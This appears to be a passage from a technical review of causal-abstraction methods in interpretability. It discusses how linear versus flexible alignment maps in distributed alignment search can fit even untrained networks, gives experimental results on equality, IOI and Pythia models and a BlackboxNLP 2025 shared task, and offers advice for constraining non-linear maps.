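The theorem revives an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we can freely choose how physical states correspond to the states of a program, almost any object implements any program. Many philosophers expected that requiring the right causal relationships would solve the problem. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss the theorem as a new version of it, because the theorem's maps pass every test by intervention. They argue that some ways of avoiding the conclusion would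 need more than an account of explanation based purely on what happens when we manipulate a system.

No reply from 2026 seems to address the theorem by name. The closest work is *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), which examines what changes of coordinates keep each causal variable in its own block. It points out that exact agreement between a network and a causal model under matching interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

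### Flexible maps on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether maps like these can be learned in practice. They compared linear maps with flexible ones, which were reversible neural networks. They started with the equality task from the original DAS paper, in which a small network compares two pairs of items. With linear maps, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer seemed to show where the network stores the variables. The most flexible map reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

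A further experiment used networks whose method the researchers had chosen. Let A, B and C be three comparisons between items. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to follow each formula in its second layer, and then tried to fit both formulas to both networks. The table gives the IIA at that layer:

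| Formula the network was trained to follow | Linear map, same formula | Linear map, other formula | Flexible map, other formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| B and (A or C) | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right formula in both networks, while flexible maps did not distinguish between the formulas. This is the strongest evidence here for preferring linear maps, because the correct answer was known in advance. But the training procedure guaranteed a linear encoding by placing each variable in its own set of neurons. The result therefore doesn't show that linear maps would identify the right method in a network that encodes its variables non-linearly.

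The experiments on language models used the name task (IOI) and four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learn the task. Flexible maps nevertheless aligned the causal model with all four, and the match was perfect when the models had random weights. The match was worse for the two smallest models after training, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which made the information harder to extract.

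The researchers also tested the 410-million-parameter model throughout its training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a flexible eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. The linear map's IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end. This IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may perform some of the computation itself.

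An untrained model can't do the task, so it violates the theorem's fifth assumption, which is needed to ensure the right answer when nothing is swapped. When the base and source inputs differ, a swap can create a new mixture of coordinates, and the map can then produce an answer that the model could not have computed on its own.

On the equality task, the flexible maps failed for a causal model that copies the first item and does everything else in one step. They stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the size of the maps, since the activations did seem to contain the item. When the researchers repeated the IOI experiment on five other training runs of the same model, they failed to find a match for one run, even though the model had learned the task. The IOI maps also needed a lot of data. Each trained on about two million swaps, 200 times as many as Huang and colleagues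 used, and IIA often stayed low for a long time before rising suddenly.

### Testing on unseen names

In the main IOI experiments, the test sentences were new but contained names that had appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names. They could no longer find a match for the untrained model, even with a flexible map. For the trained model, the flexible map still achieved perfect IIA, and the linear map's IIA was reasonably high.

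This fits the proof, in which the map stores an answer for each known combination of inputs but has no rule for new ones. An untrained network represents each name as an unrelated pattern, so what the map learns about "Anna" and "Paul" doesn't help with "Juana" and "Kristi". A trained network presumably represents the order of the names in much the same way for any names, and a map that finds this shared representation also works for new ones.

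Transfer is therefore a useful test of a map if the held-out inputs differ in the right way. The untrained model's map still looked successful on new sentences when the names were familiar. The map that Wu and colleagues fitted to a randomly initialised network also looked passable on familiar PriceTag prompts, but dropped to 0% on altered ones. Passing the test doesn't prove that the network follows the causal model, because a large map with enough varied training data could itself learn a general rule for the task and apply it to new inputs. The evidence on names also comes from only one task and one model size.

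### Non-linear projections in a shared task

In a shared task, research teams compete on the same problem. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on one that used the MIB benchmark. A single team entered the part on finding causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network before the tanh. The table gives IIA in per cent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

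| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With small network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the right option | 77 (91) | not entered | 81 (94) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |

The gains were clear for cities, at 8 to 12 points on average, and small for multiple-choice questions. There was no gain for the carry in addition, even though one might most expect a non-linear code to matter there. For cities, the small network gave no further gain over the tanh, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on a very flexible map.

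The results don't establish that Llama encodes cities' attributes non-linearly. According to Arad and colleagues, the team used the small network only during training. If the final map was an ordinary linear subspace, the extra network may have just helped gradient descent find a better one. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem and ask for further controls to check that the variables belong to the model and weren't created by the map. Fitting the same maps to an untrained Llama would be an obvious first control. The shared task measured only IIA, and a map with higher IIA doesn't always predict correctness better.

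### Choosing a map in practice

There was a similar debate earlier about probes. A more complex probe usually predicts a variable more accurately, but it may compute the variable instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers proposed several remedies but didn't agree on one, and Sutter and colleagues see the same unresolved trade-off between complexity and accuracy in alignment maps. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to believe the features are linear, and deciding case by case otherwise. They find it intuitive that the linear map's closer match to Pythia's real accuracy supports the linear hypothesis, but say they can't justify this formally.

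For predicting correctness, it seems best to start with a linear map. If it fails, it makes sense to try more dimensions, since a variable encoded on a circle needs at least two, and later layers, where the network may have made the variable linear. Copying the complete activation is also informative if the base and source inputs differ only in the variable of interest. If this produces the counterfactual label but copying a subspace never does, the encoding may well be non-linear. If copying the complete activation also fails, a richer map at the same site is unlikely to help, and the site or the causal model is probably wrong.

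A researcher who needs a non-linear map can limit its complexity. One way is to increase the map's size in steps and report the IIA at each size, for both the trained network and an untrained copy. The useful sizes are those at which the map works on the trained network but fails on the copy. Another way is to penalise complexity directly, as some probing researchers did by measuring the combined description length of the probe and its errors. A third is to limit how far the map can stretch its inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can never lengthen a vector, so they cannot magnify tiny differences between activations. The maps in DAS already have this property because their directions are orthonormal.

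Researchers should also require any non-linear map to work on inputs that differ from its training data in names, wording or format. For PriceTag, a researcher could fit the map on prompts with dollar and euro signs, choose its size on prompts with pound signs, and keep the lira prompts for the final test. The first two steps need only prompts that the model answers correctly, if the researcher uses IIA to choose the size. Fitting the same map to an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the transfer the map can achieve by itself.
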